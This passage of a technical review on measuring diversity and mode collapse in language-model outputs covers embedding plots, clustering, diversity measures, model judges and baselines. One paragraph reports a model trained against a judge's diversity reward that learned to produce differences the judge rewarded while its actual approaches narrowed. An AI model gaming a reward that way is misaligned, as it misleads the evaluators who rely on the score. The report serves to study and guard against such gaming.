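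A PCA plot is particularly likely to hide rare ideas. If a group makes up a share p of the answers and its average lies a distance D from the average of the rest, the separation adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. This is 0.25D² when p = 0.5 but about 0.02D² when p = 0.02. The first two components therefore tend to reflect differences between large groups, or broad differences in style, which leaves the rare answers plotted on top of the common ones.

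The variance figures also help to test for two tight clusters. If every answer were close to one of two points, nearly all the variance would lie along the line between those points. The measured figures rule this out for the time metaphors, but they don't rule out two loose groups. They are also weak evidence of varied ideas, because variance in sentence embeddings normally spreads over many components, and rewordings of a single metaphor can differ in many directions.

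Judging plots by eye adds another source of error. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups in their plot, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw about six in a PCA plot of the newer answers. Some of this difference may come from the different models, but neither team had a fixed rule for what counts as a group.

Such plots are still commonly used as evidence. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026), which proposes a method for making answers more varied, presents a PCA plot for the same prompt about time and concludes that the method mitigates mode collapse. *One Model, Many Modes* uses such plots more carefully. For each of 20 randomly chosen prompts from Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, it plots 20 ordinary answers alongside 200 written under ten different instructions. It prints the variance explained above each panel, includes panels in which the groups overlap, and notes that the plots do not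 establish separation in the full embedding space.

### What t-SNE and UMAP change

Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbours together rather than preserve overall distances. t-SNE converts the distances between each answer and the others into probabilities, which are high for nearby answers and close to zero for distant ones. It then moves points in the plane until the probabilities computed from the plot resemble those from the embeddings.

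The main setting in t-SNE, perplexity, is roughly the number of neighbours that matter for each point. It is an effective number, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the point's neighbour probabilities. t-SNE adjusts its scale around each point to match the chosen perplexity, so it enlarges dense groups and shrinks sparse ones.

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and draws linked points together while pushing others apart. Using more neighbours puts more emphasis on the overall arrangement. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can pack in the plot.

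| Method | What the plot mainly preserves | What it can lose or distort |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The two directions with the most variance | Small groups and differences in every other direction |
| t-SNE | Some of each point's near neighbours | Cluster sizes, gaps, overall spread and outliers |
| UMAP | Some of each point's near neighbours | Cluster sizes, gaps, overall spread and fine detail |

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, demonstrated the distortions of t-SNE with artificial data whose structure they knew:

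- They drew 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed dramatic clusters, although the data had none.
- When one group was ten times as dispersed as another, the two looked about the same size.
- They placed three groups so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the groups looked equally spaced. A perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement well with 50 points per group, but with 200 per group none of the perplexities they tried did.

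Their second result matters most for studies of mode collapse. If one model's answers are ten times as dispersed as another's, t-SNE may draw both as clumps of similar size. They also warn that perplexity should be smaller than the number of points. Some software defaults to 30 or 50, so a plot of fifty answers from one model could break this rule.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that even perfectly separated clusters in a t-SNE plot don't show how strongly the original data are clustered. The probability that t-SNE assigns to point j as a neighbour of point i is:

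p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, σᵢ is the scale around point i, and the sum runs over every other point k. Adding the same constant to all the squared distances multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

For embeddings of length one, subtracting 0.5 from every cosine adds 1 to every squared distance. The table shows two sets of 50 answers that differ in exactly this way. Each set has two groups of 25.

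| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine within a group | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Cosine between groups | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| t-SNE plot | two clear clusters | the same two clusters |

Set B is three times as diverse as set A by mean pairwise distance, but t-SNE cannot distinguish the two. Multiplying every distance by the same number also leaves the plot unchanged, because t-SNE adjusts its scales to match. Separate t-SNE plots of a base model and a tuned model therefore provide no evidence about which model's outputs are more spread out overall.

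t-SNE plots can also hide clusters and outliers. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed both groups. After they added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. The new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, so t-SNE pulled them towards it.

One test used RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed to disrupt the t-SNE plot halved its silhouette score for the true topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not weaken the plotted clusters, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the articles. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could change its clusters substantially. These deliberate attacks show that such distortions are possible, but not how often they occur with ordinary answers.

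*A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (2024) found that layouts of the same text collection could differ considerably when only the random seed changed. Which points were neighbours varied least with t-SNE, and the overall arrangement varied least with UMAP. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) found visual artifacts in UMAP plots made with identical default settings.

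In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), slight noise altered path-like shapes in t-SNE plots, and duplicating outliers changed the clusters. The second result is especially concerning for language model outputs because they often contain exact duplicates.

### The dispute over two-dimensional plots

Biologists have argued about two-dimensional plots more than language researchers have, because biologists use them to display the gene activity of thousands of cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction to two dimensions. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists was consistently above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that the lists share about 14 of the 30 neighbours. They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape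 of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant plot preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result but argued that the measures were inadequate. They tested how often a cell's neighbours in the plot belonged to the same cell type. t-SNE and UMAP scored above 90%, while PCA and the elephant scored below 62%. The t-SNE and UMAP plots lost many exact neighbours but usually replaced them with similar cells. Because the cell types came from clustering, they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

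Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use them for quantitative analysis. Chari and Pachter consider the plots counterproductive for exploration, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for that purpose. Their reply shows that t-SNE and UMAP are not arbitrary, but not that a plot can reveal how many groups exist, because its tests measured whether known types stay together. Researchers studying language model outputs usually want to find out the number of groups.

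The plots can still help check data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that plots have exposed duplicated samples, wrong labels and processing errors. In a diversity study, an isolated clump might be refusals or answers in the wrong language. The paper recommends using plots to generate hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means. It adds that clustering also requires subjective choices and can distort the data even more, because it forces every point into a discrete group.

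### Reducing the embeddings before clustering

Many text-analysis programs reduce embeddings with UMAP before clustering them. *BERTopic* (2022), which describes one widely used program, gives the usual reason: in high-dimensional spaces, the nearest and farthest points can be almost equally far away, which makes crowded regions hard to find. The reduction normally keeps more than two dimensions. The study of Sri Lankan debates reduced 1,024 dimensions to five for clustering and made a separate two-dimensional version for display. *Indicative Summarization of Long Discussions* (2023) kept ten dimensions, raised the number of neighbours from 15 to 30 to reduce the influence of local noise, and set the minimum distance to zero to pack clusters tightly.

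There is some evidence that reducing embeddings with UMAP before clustering helps. In *German Text Embedding Clustering Benchmark* (2024), UMAP improved the scores of k-means and agglomerative clustering by about 13% to 15% on average. Reducing the embeddings with PCA gave by far the worst scores. HDBSCAN did worst of the clustering methods on five of the six datasets, probably because it discarded too many texts as noise.

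These benchmarks score a method on how well it recovers categories that people have already defined, so a reduction that exaggerates the gaps between real categories will do well. But when the question is whether an output set has separate groups at all, the same exaggeration can create false groups. Clustering the full embeddings, or a shortened version that retains most of the variance, is therefore safer for measuring mode collapse. An evaluator who uses UMAP before clustering should report it and show that the main result holds without it.

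### Checks for a cluster analysis

1. **Choose the settings before looking at the results, then vary them.** The results should include the counts over a range of settings, such as minimum cluster sizes from 1% to 5% of the set. A claim that one model has more clusters than another should hold across most of that range.
2. **Use equal sample sizes and several seeds.** Repeating the analysis on equal random subsets of each model's answers, with a new seed each time, gives a median and a range for the count.
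3. **Run a control without clusters.** Generate random vectors with the same average and covariance as the real embeddings, rescale them to length one, and apply the same procedure. If the control produces as many clusters as the answers, the count is not evidence of separate groups.
4. **Read answers from every cluster.** Ten from each are often enough to reveal whether they share an idea, a format or just the model that wrote them. The share of the largest cluster and the share of noise should accompany the count.
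5. **Treat plots as illustrations.** A PCA plot needs the variance explained by its two components. A t-SNE or UMAP plot needs its settings and several runs with different seeds. To compare models by eye, plot all their answers together in one PCA projection, and take the measure of spread from the full embeddings.

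## Checking whether a measure tracks the diversity of interest

Mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score and a cluster count can rank the same two models differently, and the formulas alone don't show which ranking to trust. Researchers test the measures on constructed counterexamples and on sets of outputs whose diversity they control. They also compare the scores with sampling temperature, judges' opinions, and labels assigned without an encoder.

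### Axioms and counterexamples

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three axioms for measures that compare sets of the same size:

- Monotonicity: if some pairwise distances grow and none shrink, the score rises.
- Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with an item that is not yet in the set raises the score.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the distances causes only a tiny change in the score.

They checked fourteen existing measures, and none satisfies all three axioms. The table gives their results for some common ones.

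| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | yes | no | yes |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | no | no | yes |
| Vendi score | no | no | yes |
| Vendi score of order 2 | yes, if no cosine is negative | no | yes |
| Leinster's effective number | yes | no | yes |
| Determinant of the similarity matrix | no | no | yes |
| Share of items that are distinct | no | yes | no |

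Mean pairwise distance does not satisfy uniqueness. In the earlier example of 16 points piled on the corners of a square, moving a duplicate away from its corner lowers the score.

Three embeddings on a circle, at 0, 0.6 and 2.0 radians, show that the Vendi score is not monotonic. Moving the third embedding 0.1 radians further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because the eigenvalues depend on how much of the embeddings' squared length lies along each line, regardless of which way the embeddings point along it. At 2.0 radians, or 115 degrees, the third embedding is already more than 90 degrees from the first, so moving it further brings the two closer to lying on a single line.

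Negative cosines like this one are unusual among answers to the same prompt, but the failure can occur without them. If answers A and B each have a cosine of 0.5 with answer C and 0.1 with each other, the Vendi score is 2.51. Making A and B perpendicular, with the other cosines unchanged, lowers the score to 2.49, because C then lies closer to the plane through A and B. Errors of around 1% won't mislead anyone comparing clearly different models. Duplicates can cause a somewhat larger error. With embeddings at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 radians, where every cosine is above 0.87, replacing the middle one with a copy of the first raises the Vendi score from 1.19 to 1.23.

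However, satisfying all three axioms is not a suitable goal for a measure of mode collapse. Mironov and Prokhorenkova proved that under uniqueness and continuity, the score cannot depend on which items have duplicates. For example, two sets might be identical except that one has an extra copy of "river" and the other an extra copy of "thief". Changing the extra "thief" very slightly makes it no longer a duplicate, so by uniqueness its set must then score higher than the set with the extra "river". As the change shrinks to zero, continuity implies that the set with the exact copy of "thief" scores at least as high. The same argument works with the two words exchanged, so the scores must be equal. Replacing extra copies of "river" with "thief" one at a time therefore never changes the score, and 49 copies of "river" and one of "thief" must score the same as 25 of each.

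That result makes sense if diversity means coverage, and the paper uses the two words interchangeably. But a model that answers "river" 49 times out of 50 is closer to collapse than one that splits its answers evenly between two ideas. A measure that satisfies all the axioms ignores this difference in balance, at least when the repeated answers are exact copies.

To show that the axioms are compatible, Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy them. For each number k, MultiDimVolume finds the k items whose pairwise distances have the largest product, then adds up these products. For each threshold, IntegralMaxClique finds the largest group of items that are all at least that far apart and adds up the distances within the group. It then integrates these totals over all thresholds. Both measures are impractical for large sets, but sixteen answers have only about 65,000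 subsets to search. The measures rank the two sets of eight answers from earlier sections in opposite orders. MultiDimVolume gives 1 for the set with two groups of identical answers and 0.80 for the set with eight evenly spaced ones, while IntegralMaxClique gives 1 and 9.14. The axioms therefore don't determine which of the two sets is more diverse.

A measure may also suit one purpose but not another. Energy, the negative mean of the reciprocal pairwise distances, works well as an optimisation target because it pushes the closest items apart. But it cannot compare two sets that each contain an exact duplicate, because both score minus infinity.

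### EmbDivBench: sets of known diversity

Su and colleagues built EmbDivBench to test how 21 embedding-based measures respond to variety, balance and disparity. They sort the measures into four families. Distance-based measures, such as mean pairwise distance, summarise the distances directly, and geometry-based measures describe the extent of the embedding cloud. Distribution-based measures include the Vendi score and other entropy-related statistics. Graph-based measures treat the items as a network.

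Every set has 10,000 items, which belong to categories within broader groups. The table shows how the five sets in each test differ.

| Property | What changes across the five sets | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 categories | 10 groups, equal shares |
| Balance | from equal shares to one category with 50% of the items and four more with 30% | 50 categories in 10 groups |
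| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 groups | 50 categories, equal shares |

In the simulated version, each category is a round cloud of random points in 384 dimensions, and clouds in the same group lie near each other. In the text version, the categories are Wikipedia topics, such as anthropology, and the groups are domains, such as the humanities. Each item is a single sentence, which all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns into an embedding of 384 numbers. One of the researchers read 750 of the sentences and found that 17.9% were not about their assigned topic. This noise makes the test harder, but it doesn't obviously favour either end of a series, because the rate did not change consistently from one end to the other.

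A measure's result is the rank correlation between the true order of the five sets and their order by the measure's scores, averaged over five random seeds. Swapping two neighbouring sets in one seed lowers the correlation for that seed from 1 to 0.9.

Three of the measures need definitions:

- Graph Entropy starts from one item and divides its distance to every other item by the total of those distances. It takes the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares, then repeats this for each item and adds up the entropies.
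- Spanning-tree dispersion uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. The score is the total length of the links.
- DCScore treats each item as its own class. It converts the similarities between item i and all the items into probabilities, exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢₖ/τ), where τ is a constant that the evaluator chooses. The score is the sum of the probabilities that items have of matching themselves.

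On the simulated data, six measures had correlations of at least 0.9 with all three properties, and the results varied little between seeds: mean pairwise distance, the log-determinant, the Vendi score, its order-2 version, DCScore and Graph Entropy. On the Wikipedia sentences, no measure reached 0.9 for all three. The correlation for mean pairwise distance fell to roughly half its simulated value, and the log-determinant's correlation with disparity fell from 1.00 to 0.24.

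Each family still had at least one measure that worked well on real text. Averaged over the three properties, Graph Entropy scored 0.88, cluster inertia 0.85, nearest-neighbour distance 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. Cluster inertia is the sum of squared distances from each item to the centre of its k-means cluster, here with 200 clusters. The measures did worst on disparity in both versions of the test. Every measure responded to more than one property, so you can't tell from a higher score alone which of the three has changed.

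Convex hull volume did worst on both kinds of data. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Computing its volume in 384 dimensions is infeasible, so Su and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP and measured the hull's area. The poor result is unsurprising because the area depends only on the outermost points and UMAP doesn't preserve the overall spread.

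### What changes with the encoder, and the benchmark's advice

The researchers re-encoded the Wikipedia sentences with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and E5-Mistral. The ranking of the four families stayed the same and disparity remained the hardest property, but results for individual measures changed more. With MiniLM, mean pairwise distance did poorly on variety and balance. Qwen3 brought it up to a reasonable level on each, while E5-Mistral made it good at detecting balance but still poor at detecting variety. Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. Averaged over the three encoders, spanning-tree dispersion did better on disparity than Graph Entropy, with 0.70 against 0.61. As expected, an encoder of writing style did not capture the differences in topic.

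Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance. They recommend nearest-neighbour distance or spanning-tree dispersion for variety, Graph Entropy for balance, and spanning-tree dispersion for disparity. For general use, they suggest Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi score. In their implementation, the Vendi score took about 3% of the computing time of mean pairwise distance on 10,000 items, while spanning-tree dispersion took three and a half times as long.

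The benchmark uses only English sentences, so it doesn't show how the measures perform on paragraphs or stories. It tests each measure with one choice of settings, and other settings might change the rankings. It also checks only whether a measure puts the five sets in the right order. A measure could do that even if its value barely changed between sets, or changed by amounts unrelated to the real differences.

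### From 10,000 sentences to sixteen answers

Some of the benchmark's advice doesn't apply to studies of mode collapse, which usually compare small sets of answers to a single prompt rather than, as the benchmark does, thousands of sentences on dozens of topics.

The result for mean pairwise distance is weak partly because of how the variety test is designed. With ten topics from ten domains, 10% of the pairs share a topic and 90% come from different domains. With fifty topics from the same ten domains, 2% share a topic, 8% share only a domain, and 90% still come from different domains. If two sentences on different topics in one domain are 0.1 further apart than two sentences on the same topic, the mean rises by only 0.008. Adding topics that happen to be slightly closer to the old ones could cancel that increase.

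Going from one idea to two, by contrast, changes about half the pairs, so mean pairwise distance is much more sensitive in the range that matters for mode collapse. This doesn't explain the measure's weak result on balance with MiniLM, because the share of same-topic pairs there rises from 2% in the even set to about 27% in the most skewed one, which should have been easy to detect.

Graph Entropy has the opposite problem. It divides each distance by a total, which removes the overall scale, so shrinking every distance by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. The table adds a third set of eight answers, which are near-identical rewordings of each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between every pair.

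| Measure | Two groups of four copies | Eight evenly spaced answers | Eight near-identical rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.010 |
| Vendi score | 2.00 | 5.29 | 1.07 |
| Graph Entropy | 11.1 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Spanning-tree dispersion | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.07 |
| DCScore, τ = 1 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| DCScore, τ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 7.82 | 1.09 |

Graph Entropy gives the near-identical rewordings the highest possible score for eight items. It can detect an uneven arrangement, but not a model whose answers have all moved closer together. This limitation matters less in the benchmark, where the sets always contain many separate topics. Graph Entropy is the benchmark's best overall measure, but it is a poor choice for measuring mode collapse unless it is paired with another statistic.

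Spanning-tree dispersion transfers better. It separates all three sets and is less sensitive to outliers than mean pairwise distance. In the earlier example of ten answers with one outlier, total link length rises by 39% and mean pairwise distance by 70%. Spanning-tree dispersion also avoids a weakness of nearest-neighbour distance, which is zero whenever every answer has a copy. But exact copies add no length to the tree, so nine river answers and one thief answer score the same as five of each. The total also grows with the number of answers, as Graph Entropy does, so only sets of equal size can be compared.

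DCScore depends heavily on τ. At the benchmark's setting of 1, eight answers with mutually perpendicular embeddings score only 2.24. A smaller τ makes the score behave more like a count, but the evaluator has to justify the value, as with the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel.

An evaluator can settle such questions for a particular study by repeating the benchmark on a small scale, keeping the encoder fixed and changing the statistic. The first series of sets comes from the known-answer test for encoders, cut to sixteen answers each. A second series keeps two ideas and changes the split between them from 8 and 8 to 15 and 1. A third replaces distant ideas with closely related ones. For each series, the evaluator checks whether the score moves in the right direction and how much it moves compared with the variation between random selections.

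### Temperature sweeps

In 2021, Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant proposed testing a diversity measure by its correlation with something the experimenter controls. Su and colleagues describe two versions of the test. In one, the experimenter varies the sampling temperature, and a good measure should rise with it. In the other, crowd workers write sets of texts with either high or low diversity. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changed the form of the text and not its meaning, and that people estimated diversity of content much better than the automatic measures of the time.

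A temperature sweep is easy to run and can expose a measure that doesn't work at all, but passing it proves little, because a measure of spelling mistakes would also rise at high temperatures. Later researchers varied the number of paraphrases in a set, which controls meaning more directly. Others checked whether a measure predicted how well a model performed after training on the data. Su and colleagues object that performance may improve for reasons other than diversity, so a correlation with performance doesn't show what the measure captures.

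### Human and model judges

People find it hard to rate large sets, so asking them whether two answers are the same in the relevant respect is more practical. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* did this for solutions to maths problems. Two solutions count as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two independent labels per pair.

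The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, with 91% agreement for intermediate algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, even though half the pairs had been chosen to be the same and half to be different. The researchers resolved the disagreements themselves. A model judge, GPT-5.2, then matched the final labels 85% of the time and disagreed on only two of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had been unanimous. The test was fair because the researchers had written the judge's instructions using separate examples. Earlier instructions had led the judge to count one approach as several because of differences in notation or formatting.

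A judge's verdicts can depend strongly on its instructions. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, tested this on biological hypotheses that language models had written, each a causal chain from an initial event to an experimental finding. They edited the hypotheses in controlled ways and compared three methods of deciding whether the original and edited versions describe the same mechanism: a model judge (Claude Opus 4.6), embeddings from Amazon's Titan encoder, and TF-IDF, which measures word overlap and gives rare words more weight.

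| Edit | Judge: different | Embeddings: different | TF-IDF: different |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same mechanism | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New initial event | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| New intermediate step | 13% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the initial event changes the explanation but leaves most of the text intact, so the overall similarity stays high. The percentages for embeddings and TF-IDF also depend on a similarity cut-off. A stricter cut-off would classify more pairs as different, but these might include pairs that differ only in wording.

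The same judge labeled only 38% of the pairs with a new initial event as different when it had no criteria for what counts as the same mechanism. It labeled 96% as different when instructed to compare the initial event, the route and the outcome separately. Reversing the order of the two hypotheses changed 5.6% of the verdicts. Byun and colleagues conclude that how equivalence is defined is itself a measurement choice. A study that uses a judge therefore needs to publish the full instructions and test them on edited pairs, including pairs that should count as the same.

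Judges also become unreliable when a model trains against them. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* describes training a small Qwen model with a reward for solutions that a Qwen judge placed in rare groups. During training, the number of distinct approaches among sixteen correct solutions fell by 18% according to that judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in the reward. The model had learned to produce differences that the Qwen judge rewarded without broadening its approaches. Evaluating a model with the same measure used to train it can therefore hide a loss of diversity.

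### Approaches to maths problems

Once a judge has sorted solutions by approach, researchers can use these labels to test embedding measures. The same study did this with 469 problems that allow at least three approaches. For each problem, it paired sets of four correct solutions so that one set covered one more approach than the other, then counted how often each measure gave the set with more approaches the higher score.

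Cosine distance did well at telling sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but much worse at telling two from three and three from four. The pattern was the same with five encoders, including two for code, and with sets of six solutions. Overlap of word sequences, the share of distinct equations, and a method that uses a language model to divide solutions into steps all declined similarly.

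Some of this decline would happen even with a good encoder. Four solutions form six pairs. Going from one approach to two makes four of those pairs differ in approach, but adding a third or fourth approach changes only one more pair each time. Moderate noise can mask a change in one pair more easily than a change in four.

Comparisons of individual pairs show that the encoders also contribute to the problem. For all three models that wrote the solutions, cosine distance separated same-approach from different-approach pairs less well than the two other distances tested. Simple overlap of two-word sequences worked best for two of the models.

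The researchers traced the errors to two features of mathematical writing. Correct solutions share a lot of text, such as restated conditions and answer formats, whatever their approach. The median word overlap was 61%, and the measures did worse on problems with more overlap. Superficial edits that don't change the method, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were also enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

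For three language models, sets of solutions that covered more labeled approaches also gave better results than sets of the same size that covered fewer. This held whether the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by a scoring model, and also when a set counted as correct if any solution in it was correct. The result supports using approach labels when diversity is measured to decide how much repeated sampling can help.

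### Exact matches on one-word answers

When each answer is one word, diversity can be measured without an encoder or a judge. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models 96 questions of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each, then merged plurals and spelling variants and counted the words. In 28 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". When the prompt asked only for a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

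A model's main score is the average surprisal of its answers. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ of its share among all the other models' answers, with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. A share of one half gives 1 bit, and a share of one eighth gives 3 bits. This score measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with those of other models. To measure repetition within a model, Parikh divides the number of distinct answers by the number of samples. The two measures have a correlation of 0.85 across models, but they can differ. For example, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for cheese all eight times, which is unusual but completely repetitive.

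The census began with a pilot that used embeddings of free-form answers and ranked ernie-4.5 as the model with the most distinctive content. Inspection showed that the embedding distance came from its long answers and formatting, not from the differences in content that the study was about. With one-word answers, ernie-4.5 was in the more conventional half of the models, and it never gave an answer that no other model had given.

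One-word prompts can themselves distort the results. Parikh asked the same questions without the length instruction and recorded the first answer each reply committed to. Oak still led with 95%, but models' rankings on the two versions correlated at only 0.58. Categories of people changed most. For painters, the most common one-word answer was "Picasso", while longer replies most often named Vincent van Gogh first. Exact matching reliably shows which item a model chooses, but it can't show how varied the model's stories or arguments are.

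### More directions without clearly more ideas

An experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues with reworded metaphor prompts shows how much an embedding statistic can change without a matching change in labelled ideas. They tested five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, all fixed before they saw any results. Each alternative asked for a metaphor that was creative, avoided clichés, drew inspiration from an unexpected domain, used the voice of a poet known for startling imagery, or differed from what most language models would write.

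The poet prompt had the largest effect. Across the pooled answers of fifteen models, the effective rank of the centred embeddings rose from 43.7 to 120.2, and the participation ratio from 13.8 to 44.8. The average effective rank within a single model rose from 17.4 to 28.9. Length doesn't explain the gains, since this prompt produced the shortest answers.

The effective number of ideas, by contrast, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, and to 3.97 with the instruction to avoid what other models would write. These numbers come from Claude Fable 5, which sorted 100 answers for each combination of topic and wording by main idea. The smallest p-value for these changes was 0.39, so the data don't show an increase in the number of ideas.

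The labelling could have missed an increase in the number of ideas, because it kept an idea only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it. New ideas that each appeared only a few times were not counted. The share of answers that didn't fit a retained idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers may express additional ideas, or they may be too obscure to classify. The share of the most common idea fell, which suggests that the rewording reduced concentration. But a tripled effective rank is not evidence that the number of ideas tripled, because varied wording and imagery also spread embeddings over more directions.

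The labels agree better with statistics that measure total spread. Under the original prompt, Schaeffer and colleagues ranked the twelve topics by the share of their most common idea and by Rao's quadratic entropy, which is nearly the same as mean pairwise distance. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.61 for diversity within models and 0.68 for the pooled answers. Time, which had looked varied by effective rank and participation ratio, was the second least diverse topic by ideas. With only twelve topics, the correlations are imprecise, and some topics ranked very differently depending on the measure. Hope, for example, was fourth from the bottom by spread within models but second from the top by effective number of ideas.

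### Matching the measure to the purpose

These results support using different measures for different questions, each with a check that can fail for a different reason.

| Purpose | Main measure | Check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether separate users get similar answers | Mean pairwise distance | Share of the most common labelled idea |
| How many kinds of answer a model gives | Effective number of labelled ideas | Vendi score, with reference scores for paraphrases and unrelated texts |
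| Whether rare answers still appear | Number of distinct ideas in samples of equal size | Spanning-tree dispersion, after reading the outliers |
| How many near-copies a set contains | Nearest-neighbour distance | Rate of exact duplicates |
| Which item a model names | Effective number from exact matches | The same prompts without a length limit |
| How many approaches a model tries on maths problems | Groups from a model judge with published criteria | Human labels for a sample of pairs, and another judge |
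| How diverse a collection of thousands of texts is | Vendi score | Graph Entropy for balance, spanning-tree dispersion for disparity |
| Whether training on a diversity reward worked | A measure or judge that played no part in the reward | A blind reading of answers from before and after training |

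## Setting a baseline for calling outputs collapsed

Even a well-chosen measure can show that outputs have collapsed only when compared with a baseline, because some prompts naturally produce similar answers. For example, one of the queries that Jiang and colleagues list as open-ended asks for a paraphrase of a given sentence. Every correct answer has the same meaning, so a good encoder will give any two of them a high cosine similarity, whoever wrote them. An average cosine similarity of 0.85 would be normal for that request but would suggest heavy repetition if the request were for a joke on any topic.

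The table lists the possible baselines, starting with the easiest for a model to exceed.

| Baseline | What greater similarity among the model's answers would show |
|---|---|
| Answers to different prompts | The answers respond to the prompt |
| Answers to the same prompt that express different ideas | Some of the model's answers share ideas or wording |
| The base model's answers to the same prompt | The tuned model is narrower than the model it came from |
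| Human answers to the same prompt | The model is narrower than a group of people |
| A target distribution | The model repeats itself more than its stated purpose calls for |

Claims about the effect of training need a before-and-after comparison, so the base model is the right baseline for them. The other four baselines have all appeared in the debate over whether language models have become a "hivemind".

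### The Artificial Hivemind results

Jiang and colleagues took 100 queries that real users had sent to a chatbot and human reviewers had confirmed were open-ended. More than 70 models each answered every query 50 times at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The team embedded the answers with text-embedding-3-small and computed the average pairwise cosine similarity within each set, meaning each model's 50 answers to a query. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the sets from the 25 models in the main paper, and in 70% of the sets from the full list of models.

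The team then tried min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the most likely one, at a temperature of 2.0. The paper reports that 81% of response pairs still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average cosine similarity between two models' answers to the same query ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was highest for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. Two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

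Two further checks suggest that the result doesn't depend on exact wording or on a few narrow queries. In a test with 42 models and 30 queries, the average cosine similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to a paraphrase. Average similarity was 0.800 for queries that people considered highly open-ended and 0.837 for less open-ended ones.

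As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues randomly paired answers from the whole collection. These pairs had cosines between 0.1 and 0.2, so a cosine of 0.8 looks extreme by comparison.

### Why different prompts are too easy a baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the random pairing on answers from 43 of the original models and got a median cosine of about 0.11, with 0.8 at the 99.95th percentile. But a typical pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, two texts that share no subject, vocabulary or format. Any two people answering the same question in the same language would easily exceed this baseline, and so would any model that stays on topic.

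The random-pair check is still useful for finding the similarity score that an encoder gives to unrelated texts. But it can't separate the similarity that any writers' responses to the same prompt would share from the similarity that a model adds.

### Same prompt, different ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. Such pairs share a topic, a language and usually a format. The cosine similarity between their embeddings estimates how similar answers appear when they have only the prompt in common.

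The team identified these pairs in two ways. In one, they clustered the embedded answers to each of 50 prompts and kept only pairs of answers from different clusters. In the other, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assign each answer to one core idea, without using embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
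| Different prompts | 0.11 | close to 0% | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |

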